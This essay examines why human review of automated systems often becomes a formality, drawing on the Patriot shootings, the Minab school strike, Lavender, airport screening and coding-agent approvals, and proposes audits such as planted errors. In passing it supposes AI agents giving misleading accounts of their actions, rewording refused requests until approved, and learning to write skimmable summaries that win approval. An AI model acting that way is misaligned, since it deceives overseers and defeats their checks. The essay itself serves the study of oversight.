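An agent's own account of its actions is more likely to mislead the person reviewing them. If an agent asks to delete a folder and explains that it contains only temporary files, the reviewer may read the explanation and never open the folder. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

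Few experiments have studied how people supervise agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with AI agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents worked well when they had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary. But plausible plans led people to trust agents that were wrong. Asking a person to approve the plan first, as many agent products do, may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

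### The Patriot shootings

The clearest military example is the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles largely by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

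People were supervising the system on both occasions. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with too little practice at recognising false alarms. The crew that fired had only moments to decide, and could have been killed if they had wrongly held fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties. An object that Patriot crews saw was therefore thousands of times more likely to be friendly than hostile, much as nearly all agent actions in the example are harmless. The board concluded that the Army had run Patriot largely automatically, which might suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit this war. It recommended changing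 the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. It also found faults in the equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft, so inattentive crews were only part of the problem.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews for many years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation had turned operators into monitors of a system that rarely needed them, a job people do badly. The Army had also treated automation as a reason to train crews less, even though judging whether the machine was wrong required more expertise than operating it by hand.

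In laboratory studies, people usually become reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, yet these crews let the system fire at friendly aircraft. The machine's classification, their training and the fear of a missile all pushed them toward treating the aircraft as threats. Predictions based on one effect alone can therefore be badly wrong about a real control room.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that people overseeing AI agents can step in usefully only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it, all before a small error becomes a serious one. This fits the Patriot case well, because the crews had the authority to stop a launch but knew too little about how the system failed and had very little time.

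### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone cannot show whether users were paying attention. In the example, 99.1% of the flagged items are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.1% of them.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

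Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but it would put them in much the same position as a Patriot crew, monitoring a system that usually works. The figures compare different groups of users, and people who trust the agent more may also use it more. The figures also do not show how many harmful actions either group caught.

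Mitchell and colleagues think this kind of supervision gradually destroys the ability to supervise. A programmer who lets an agent write code gets less practice writing it and becomes worse at spotting mistakes, and a newcomer may never learn enough to spot them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation", in which a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

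Approvals could also make the agents worse, because developers may treat them as a sign of success when training the next version. If tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent could learn to write more of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

Some of their evidence for skill loss is weak, such as users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find precancerous growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the months after. The clinics did not assign patients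 at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. But these were experienced doctors, and the decline appeared within months.

### Which remedies are worth their cost

At the stricter filter setting, the ten reviewers in the example have about 24 spare hours a day between them, which is less than the four main remedies would take.

| Remedy | Assumption | Review hours used a day |
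|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Ten minutes away after every 40 | 12 |
| Showing the item before the machine's verdict | 20 more seconds for each item | 6 |
| Keeping some work manual | Three hours a week for each reviewer | 6 |
| Seeded errors | Enough to make a quarter of all items harmful | 9 |

Rotation has some of the oldest evidence behind it. When Mackworth let volunteers alternate half-hours of watching with half-hours of rest, their detection did not decline. The airport results suggest that breaks matter less when the image stays on the screen and the pace is moderate, though they still reduce distress. Buser proposes sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Rotation can also take up less working time than the table suggests, because reviewers can do other work during breaks. Airport screeners move to other jobs at the checkpoint, and an agent reviewer could spend the ten minutes writing up an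 earlier case. However, rotation does not address the rarity of harmful actions.

Hiding the machine's output until the reviewer has formed a view directly addresses automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, including one in which people made their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People also liked the designs less. The National Academies consider it an open question when an AI system should present its information, because the best timing may depend on the task.

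For people reviewing agent actions, the easiest version is to show the command and the files it would affect, ask for a decision, and only then show the agent's explanation and the filter's score. Reviewers will still know that the filter flagged the item, because that is why they received it. The organisation could hide this by mixing flagged items with the audit sample of unflagged actions. But if reviewers used all their spare time to check 730 unflagged actions, the share of harmful items they see would fall from 6.5% to about 3.9%, which would make the harmful ones easier to miss.

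Manual work may keep people alert as well as skilled. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. At first the volunteers noticed few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more failures than people who had only monitored.

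That experiment measured attention within a few sessions, and it is less clear how much practice would prevent a loss of skill over years. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. For example, someone who reviews database changes would make some of them personally. This takes more time than the six hours in the table if the agent would have done the same work in minutes, and managers may be tempted to cancel the practice whenever the queue grows.

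### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airport screening has used seeded errors for many years. In *threat image projection*, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener reports it. Managers can then calculate a detection rate for each screener, which they couldn't do from real threats alone because those are far too rare.

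Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' detection rate on seeded images is related to how well they find real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners had seen at one airport over four years, along with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the seeded images were also more likely to find the items in the covert tests. Detection was higher for the seeded images, so this rate is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

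A fair score also requires many images. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that repeated tests always ranked the screeners in the same order. Buser considers this enough for a first indication but recommends at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability also fell over time. Reaching 0.7 took 92 images in the first six months but 205 by the end of the four years. Average scores had risen, which probably left smaller differences between screeners to measure. Buser suggests replacing about 10% of the images each year so that screeners don't memorize them.

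The organisation in the example could measure how often its reviewers catch planted actions without taking much of their time. If it planted actions equal to 2% of the flagged items at the stricter setting, reviewers would see about 21 a day and spend 42 minutes on them in total. After a week, it would have about 100 results for the whole team. If the team caught 80, its true catch rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. Each reviewer would see only about two planted actions a day, so a similarly precise score for one person would take around ten weeks.

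Seeded errors may also improve detection by making errors less rare. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When they added more displays with a T, raising the share to 25%, students found more of the original targets. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, planted examples raised detection from 68% to 76%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew people's eyes first to shapes that resembled the planted letter, without making them search more of the display. An organisation that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore train its reviewers to look for deletions without learning whether they would notice a stolen password. It needs to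 plant examples of many kinds of harm, including ones that the filter has missed.

There is also some evidence from professionals. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners viewed a set of images full of banned objects between sets where such objects were rare. The screeners found more of the objects in the full set, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again. Carnegie Mellon University researchers who had 108 people watch simulated surveillance video for two hours have suggested planting simulated threats for other kinds of screeners as well.

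Such bursts can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested in an earlier set of experiments, only a burst of common targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, though their students were looking for simple letters and made very few false alarms to begin with. Seeding is also not always the best use of people's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

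Raising the share of harmful items to a quarter, as in Becker's first experiment, would take about 263 planted actions a day at the stricter setting and more than 3,200 at the looser one. The latter would require 108 hours of review, more than the ten reviewers could manage. A modest number of planted actions is enough to measure reviewers' performance under almost any filter, but planting enough to make harm seem common is practical only when the filter is already fairly precise.

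Planted actions carry risks that a planted image of a gun does not. If a reviewer approves a planted command to delete a database, the system must not run it. Planted actions must also look like the agents' ordinary work, or reviewers may learn to recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues, whose work Buser cites, found that about a third of the threat images they examined looked unrealistic.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the score instead of the purpose behind it. They suggest responding to a missed planted error with a break, a change of task or more training. If an organisation punished every miss, reviewers would have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and their scores would improve even as they blocked more of the agents' legitimate work. Organisations should therefore record how often each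 reviewer wrongly stops a harmless action, as well as how many planted errors they catch.

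## How review failed before the Minab school strike

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes in the items they are given, but they do not help when the record reviewers rely on is wrong and nobody rechecks it. This seems to have happened before 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

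The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about the review comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. A preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, according to *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report of 11 March by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues. The closest thing to an official admission came from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign. He testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

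### How many people died

Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and treats this total as a minimum. It also lists at least 95 wounded. In April the Minab County prosecutor gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The earlier Iranian figure was 168.

The two most detailed counts differ by only one, but higher numbers still circulate. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited at least 175 deaths in a July letter to the Pentagon. Some news reports say that 168 children died, although the prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier total for all victims, not just children.

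### A label older than the school

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of places that US forces might attack. Each entry has one organisation responsible for keeping it up to date. For the Minab site, this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with targeting cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

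The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, so the military label was correct at first. The label was still there when the DIA passed the entry to Central Command, whose officers used the old data to create coordinates for the strike. By then, changes to the site were visible in satellite pictures.

| When | What the pictures show |
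|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence cuts the building off from the base, the watchtowers disappear and three public entrances open |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area |
| 2022 | New walls around a neighbouring medical clinic |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children in the schoolyard |

It is less clear whether a reviewer would have noticed. Former military officials told Semafor that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new pictures with old ones (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). That is plausible for the fence, which means little to someone who doesn't know it is new, but less convincing for a painted sports field or a yard full of children, which a single picture would show.

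The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer images might have helped less than having someone examine the existing ones and ask whether the building was still military. A web search could have prompted the same question, since the school had been online for years and appeared in Iranian business listings.

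### A note in the wrong system

In 2019 one analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Officers who later consulted the database could not see the note. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but the database entry did not change.

The senators' letter and the press reports do not explain what those later reviews involved. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July asking how analysts formally report a concern about a target and what happens to the target afterwards. The answers matter because repeated reviews, like layered filters, add little if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of missing an error like this. Three reviewers who independently examine fresh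 evidence would all miss it about 34% of the time. If they all read the same old label instead, that figure would stay at 70%, and each miss would be recorded as three successful validations.

An organisation can fix this gap with little effort. A doubt about a target, or about an agent's permission to access a system, should appear where people approve the action and stay there until somebody resolves it.

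### Warnings that commanders could pass over

The targeting system also warned its users that some of the Iranian intelligence was years old and needed rechecking. CNN reported this on 7 July, citing three people familiar with the decisions. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an English summary of CNN's report, a target needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list, and senior commanders approved the targets despite the warnings. Two of the sources said these approvals contributed directly to the attack on the school. According to Common Dreams, they gave "expediency" as the commanders' reason.

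Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. They began with moving targets and with places that posed an immediate threat to US forces, and left fixed sites until later. The record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old, and the war started before they reached it.

This order made sense for protecting US forces, because information about a missile launcher can be out of date within hours. But it ranked records by the danger of leaving a target standing, without considering the danger of hitting the wrong one. The base was also a fixed site, so if it was too unimportant to recheck before the first day, commanders could presumably have left it for a later day.

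Cooper may have had a reason for urgency. He told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account, in which analysts gave the site low priority. Experts also told The Washington Post that being beside or even inside a military compound does not make a school a lawful target.

The time needed to recheck a target is not public. If it took an hour, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 fixed sites in a 40-hour week. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA and the NGA have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands, and the senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. On those assumptions, the work looks possible. But the analysts were also handling new targets, hundreds of which were added to the list in the final weeks. Jack Shanahan,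 the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The warnings may have been easy to dismiss because they only flagged a record's age. The same warning would appear on an old record of a barracks that has not changed since 2013 and on one of a building that now holds 200 children. If hundreds of targets carried the warning, commanders could not have used it to tell which ones to worry about. But they did know that these records might be out of date, and they could approve the targets anyway. If the software had required an analyst to enter a new check before a target could be added, someone would have had to look at Minab or leave it off the list.

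### The checks before approval

US forces normally put a target through several further checks. Lawyers review it, and then a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Semafor's sources said reviewers also check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the NGA.

It is unclear who approved the school as a target and which of these checks took place. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is uncertain whether the command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

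Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, explains why the lawyers probably could not have caught the error. Lawyers assess whether a target is lawful based on the facts they receive, and the DIA had labeled the building as part of a base. A lawyer could have asked when someone last confirmed the label, but answering would have required imagery analysis, which was other people's job.

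According to Semafor's sources, a last-minute reviewer who noticed something odd would normally send the target for computer analysis, which can compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel and find changes. Nobody has said whether that happened here. The software is well suited to finding a new fence, but it would have examined a site only after a person became suspicious, which reverses the usual order of a filter.

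Shared responsibility may have made these failures worse. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In the Minab case, officials said in March that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the data. Just Security argues that the duty to verify it extended beyond the DIA to Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commanders who approved the strike.

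More than one missile hit the school, so in theory there was a chance to stop after the first. Witnesses disagree about how much time passed between the hits. A father outside the building told The Washington Post that further blasts came five or ten seconds after the first, and a teacher put the gap at under a minute. In another account, the principal had time to move pupils into a prayer room and telephone their parents before the second missile struck that room. If the gap was only a few seconds, no one had time to review the first hit, and only a review before launch could have helped.

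### The review after the strike

The military assesses the results of a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit its intended target. Analysts finished both within a week and concluded that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In the third, DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Commanders had not ordered this stage as of early July.

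The investigation after the strike could not have saved anyone in Minab, but it might have protected people elsewhere, because US forces kept striking Iranian targets for weeks and other entries in the same database were also out of date. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, so those still choosing targets may not have known about the findings.

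A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had appointed an investigator from outside Central Command, and the official said this inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the DIA and other agencies might be at fault. That is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own work, but it does not justify withholding the lessons. One of CNN's sources also said that both reviews could have run at the same time.

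The outside investigator submitted findings in April. On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The US official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. There was no sign of a release by early December.

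### People, old data or AI

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Two people familiar with the Maven Smart System told The Washington Post that it had suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during the planning. The system used Anthropic's Claude models.

Semafor's sources rejected this explanation on 18 March. They said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base in Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a human-made list for years. In their view, people had missed changes in the imagery and failed to record public information, and AI might well have caught both. Officials also told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

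Bloomberg's September account of the Pentagon inquiry was broader than Semafor's. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the findings described old intelligence and a wrong classification, but also compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These officials knew the results of an inquiry that had hardly begun when Semafor published. Semafor's sources were partly describing common practice and could not say which checks were done for this target.

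Staff cuts may also have contributed. According to Harici's summary, Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. A larger team of specialists might have asked what stood next to the base, but no published evidence shows that this target would have reached them, and they would still have needed the right information.

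Cooper said on 11 March that AI helps people sift data and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If this is true, Semafor and Bloomberg could both be right. None of the accounts describes software launching a missile without approval. The dispute is about what the people who approved the target knew and how carefully they checked it.

Separating the original mistake from the failure to catch it resolves much of the disagreement. The label predates the fence, which was up by 2016, and Project Maven began in 2017, so AI did not create the label. AI could still have helped the mistake go unnoticed. Its speed may have left people less time to check each entry, and a ranked list with precise coordinates may look more thoroughly checked than the old entries behind it. Just Security warns that a system like Maven could give an old classification "a false aura of analytical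 confidence".

The Pentagon could probably determine whether this happened in Minab from its own records, which should show whether Maven displayed the age warning beside the target, how long the approving officer spent on the target, and whether anyone opened a recent picture. If Maven dropped the warning when it imported the entry, much of the blame would lie with the software's design. CNN's sources say commanders knew of the warnings, which points more towards haste. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) calls AI's part in the strike unclear, which seems right until the Pentagon releases those details.

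### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. The changes address some of the failures better than others.

| Failure before the strike | Reported change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers did not act on visible signs of a school | Maven flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian, with more open-source information | Someone still has to act on the flag |
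| The database kept an old label | None to the database itself | Maven cannot correct the entry |
| The analyst's note was in an unconnected tool | None reported | Another note could go unseen |
| Commanders passed over warnings | Stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets | It is not public whether a commander can still override a warning |
| Civilian-harm teams had lost most of their staff | None reported | The Pentagon's centre still had nine people in July |

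More AI checking is a sensible response to the first failure. Software can compare every fixed target with recent pictures and public maps, without waiting for a person to become suspicious. It could also flag that a building has a playground, which would give a commander a much stronger reason to stop than a warning that the target's record is ten years old.

The extra work might be modest. Suppose one target in 1,000 is really a civilian building, and the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a first day with 1,000 targets, it would raise about 51 flags, roughly one of them correct. At an hour each, a team of ten could check them all in a little over five hours. These rates are invented, and Central Command has published no real ones. Even with enough time to check every flag, reviewers who saw about 50 false alarms for each real one would be strongly tempted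 to dismiss flags unchecked, particularly in the last hours before an attack.

The changes also leave the authoritative database unchanged. If Maven flags the school and an analyst removes it from one strike list, the old label will still be in the database when someone draws up the next list. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worried that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

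### How far the case applies to other reviews

The Minab strike is weaker evidence about machine filters than early commentary suggested. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and no published account shows a reviewer accepting a false detection from an image-recognition model. The strike therefore provides little evidence about how well people check the yellow boxes that Maven draws on video. It also doesn't show how often target review fails. It became known because so many children died, and the military has not said how many wrong targets its reviewers removed from the lists before the war or how many other old entries led to strikes.

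The case is stronger evidence about what human approval can achieve. Several people probably had the authority to take the school off the list, but their approval gave little protection against the error because the label they saw was wrong, the analyst's doubt was not shown with it, and the warnings did not require them to look further.

People who approve the actions of AI agents can easily end up in the same position. Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage folder that the company's register lists as old test data. The reviewer checks the register, sees the same description and approves the deletion. But the agent took its information from that register, and two years ago another team began keeping customer records in the folder. An engineer mentioned this in a chat channel that the reviewer never reads. The reviewer needed to open the folder, or the system needed to refuse the deletion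 until somebody had, because a more careful reading of the request would not have revealed the customer records.

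## Telling real review from a formality

An auditor who looked up the folder deletion a month later would find a request, a reviewer's name and an approval, whether the reviewer had checked the register or approved the request without reading anything. *Nominal review* is review that is still recorded but no longer changes outcomes. It can be worse than no review, because other people rely on a check that nobody made.

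### How a check loses its effect

Organisations seldom make review meaningless on purpose. Suppose a manager, worried about the backlog at the looser filter setting, asks the ten reviewers to clear the whole list every day, which gives them 21 seconds an item. After a few months, 21 seconds looks like the normal time for a review, and the manager may use it to plan next year's staffing.

Software can also make approving easier than refusing. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes, a reviewer who refuses 18 items spends half of a six-hour day writing them. Some systems treat silence as approval. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the drone software fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

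Often the reviewer cannot see the evidence. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to audit an agent's work, but Mitchell and colleagues find that the tools for doing this are virtually absent. If an agent asks for approval to update the customer table without showing which rows will change, the reviewer can judge little beyond whether the description sounds reasonable.

Even a reviewer who sees the evidence may have no power to act on it. A senior manager may routinely overrule refusals, or the agent may already have taken the action. An agent might also keep rewording a refused request until somebody approves it. Reviewers who find that their refusals change nothing have little reason to keep refusing.

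Reviewers who barely control a system may still take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at what they suddenly had to do.

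The last person to sign is sometimes at fault. A reviewer who had ten minutes, the complete file and a working stop button, and never opened the file, deserves much of the blame for what follows, and far more than one who had 21 seconds and a one-line description. But an organisation that wants someone to hold responsible gets a signature either way, so it has little incentive to give reviewers ten minutes.

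### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known allegation of nominal review in war concerns Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported it on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and listed up to 37,000 of them.

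In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, Abraham wrote that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

This check could catch only one kind of mistake. The officers told Abraham that the militant groups had no women in their armed wings, so a woman on the list had to be an error. The check would miss a man whom Lavender had marked because he shared a fighter's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a fighter.

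The army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample and concluding that it was right 90% of the time, according to Ynetnews. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on its list, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700. If a tenth of those were women, reviewers who never got anyone's sex wrong would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 errors, raising the list's accuracy from 90% to 90.9%.

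Random sampling was a sound way to measure the list's overall accuracy, but it could not identify which people made up the 10% who were wrongly listed. That required checking each person, and the army seems to have treated the sample as a reason to stop doing so. One officer, whom Abraham called B., said that verifying a target took "just a few seconds" and that officers had done more checks at first, Common Dreams reported.

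Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or about three and a half days for ten people working six hours a day. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts working the same hours about 62 days. An army could find 100 analysts, but reviews that long would have kept it from producing targets as quickly as commanders wanted. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors "were always pressuring us" for more. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence official had told Middle East Eye the year before that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

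### The denial, and what has come out since

The Israeli military, the IDF, rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people confirmed as lawful targets. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. Its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. A few days later a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender for collecting and analysing information, UPI (2024) reported.

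Much of this could be true even if the officers' account is also true. An army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on an international law blog, also found the two accounts partly consistent, and argued that what mattered was what analysts did after the machine's initial screening. The IDF's statement sets out what analysts must do, but omits how long they took and how many names they rejected, the two figures that would help most.

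The accounts do contradict each other on whether the software made predictions, and here other evidence favours the officers. In April 2024 the Guardian reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024), published that September, examined four digital tools that the military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The organisation had sent the military detailed questions on 13 May but had received no reply by publication.

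*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that a related system, Gospel, had a fairly limited role in targeting, but wrote in this article that the reports about Lavender challenged many such assumptions. The article also warned that nobody could fully verify those reports without access to the military's systems.

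The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's description of their own practice, supported by a few similar accounts. Six officers are too few to show what was typical across an army. If the software recorded when analysts opened and approved each name, the military could determine this from its logs.

### Admitting that nobody looked

An organisation that cannot review everything properly can say so. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does this by labelling products made without human involvement "machine-generated GEOINT". A commander who sees that label knows that any checking still has to be done.

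The label can change what people do with the same data. Suppose a map shows 1,000 vehicles detected by a model, of which 700 are real. A planner who believes that analysts checked the map might allow for 50 errors. A planner who knows that nobody checked it, and that the model is right about 70% of the time, will allow for 300 and perhaps ask for a second source before acting. The second planner needs the accuracy figure, preferably a recent one for similar terrain, because the label shows only that no person was involved.

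Labelling some products may also lead a commander to assume that an analyst carefully examined the rest, which would be wrong if the analyst had only 18 seconds. The label can get lost when a language model combines thousands of detections into a summary. People can also learn to ignore it, much as commanders passed over the warnings about old records before the Minab strike.

The organisation running agents would be equally open if it recorded its 8,000 or so automatic decisions as automatic. If one of them was harmful, investigators would look at whoever wrote the rule, and no reviewer would take the blame for an action they had never seen. But honest labelling doesn't make every unreviewed action acceptable. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, an accurate record that nobody checked the action won't restore the data.

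### Five measures of a working review

An outsider with access to an organisation's records, such as an auditor or a regulator, can look at five things:

- how long reviewers spend on each item
- how often they override the machine
- whether their overrides prove right
- whether they can explain a past decision
- whether outcomes differ from what would have happened without review

A reviewer *overrides* the machine by refusing what it proposes, for example by striking a name from a target list or stopping an agent's action. A low override rate is ambiguous. In targeting, it may mean the filter rarely picks the wrong person. With AI agents, it may mean the agents are well behaved, or that the filter flags too many harmless actions. In either setting, it may also mean the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

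Suppose four teams each receive 1,070 flagged actions in a day, the number at the stricter filter setting.

| Team | Harmful actions received | Actions stopped | Override rate | Stopped actions that were harmful | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 73 | 6.8% | 63 | 7 |
| Stops actions at random | 70 | 73 | 6.8% | 5 | 65 |
| Stops only blatant cases | 70 | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 65 |
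| Careful, with safer agents | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 0 |

The careful team and the random team have the same override rate, but 86% of the careful team's overrides were right, compared with 7% of the random team's, so rechecking the overrides tells them apart. Rechecking does not separate the last two teams, because both stopped five actions and were right every time, yet one approved 65 harmful actions and the other approved none.

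To tell those two apart, someone has to recheck approvals as well. A random 100 approvals from the team that stops only blatant cases would contain about six harmful actions, with about a one in 500 chance of containing none. Rechecking them at two minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes. Auditing a sample of unflagged actions would take far longer, because the filter has already concentrated the harmful actions among the items that reviewers see.

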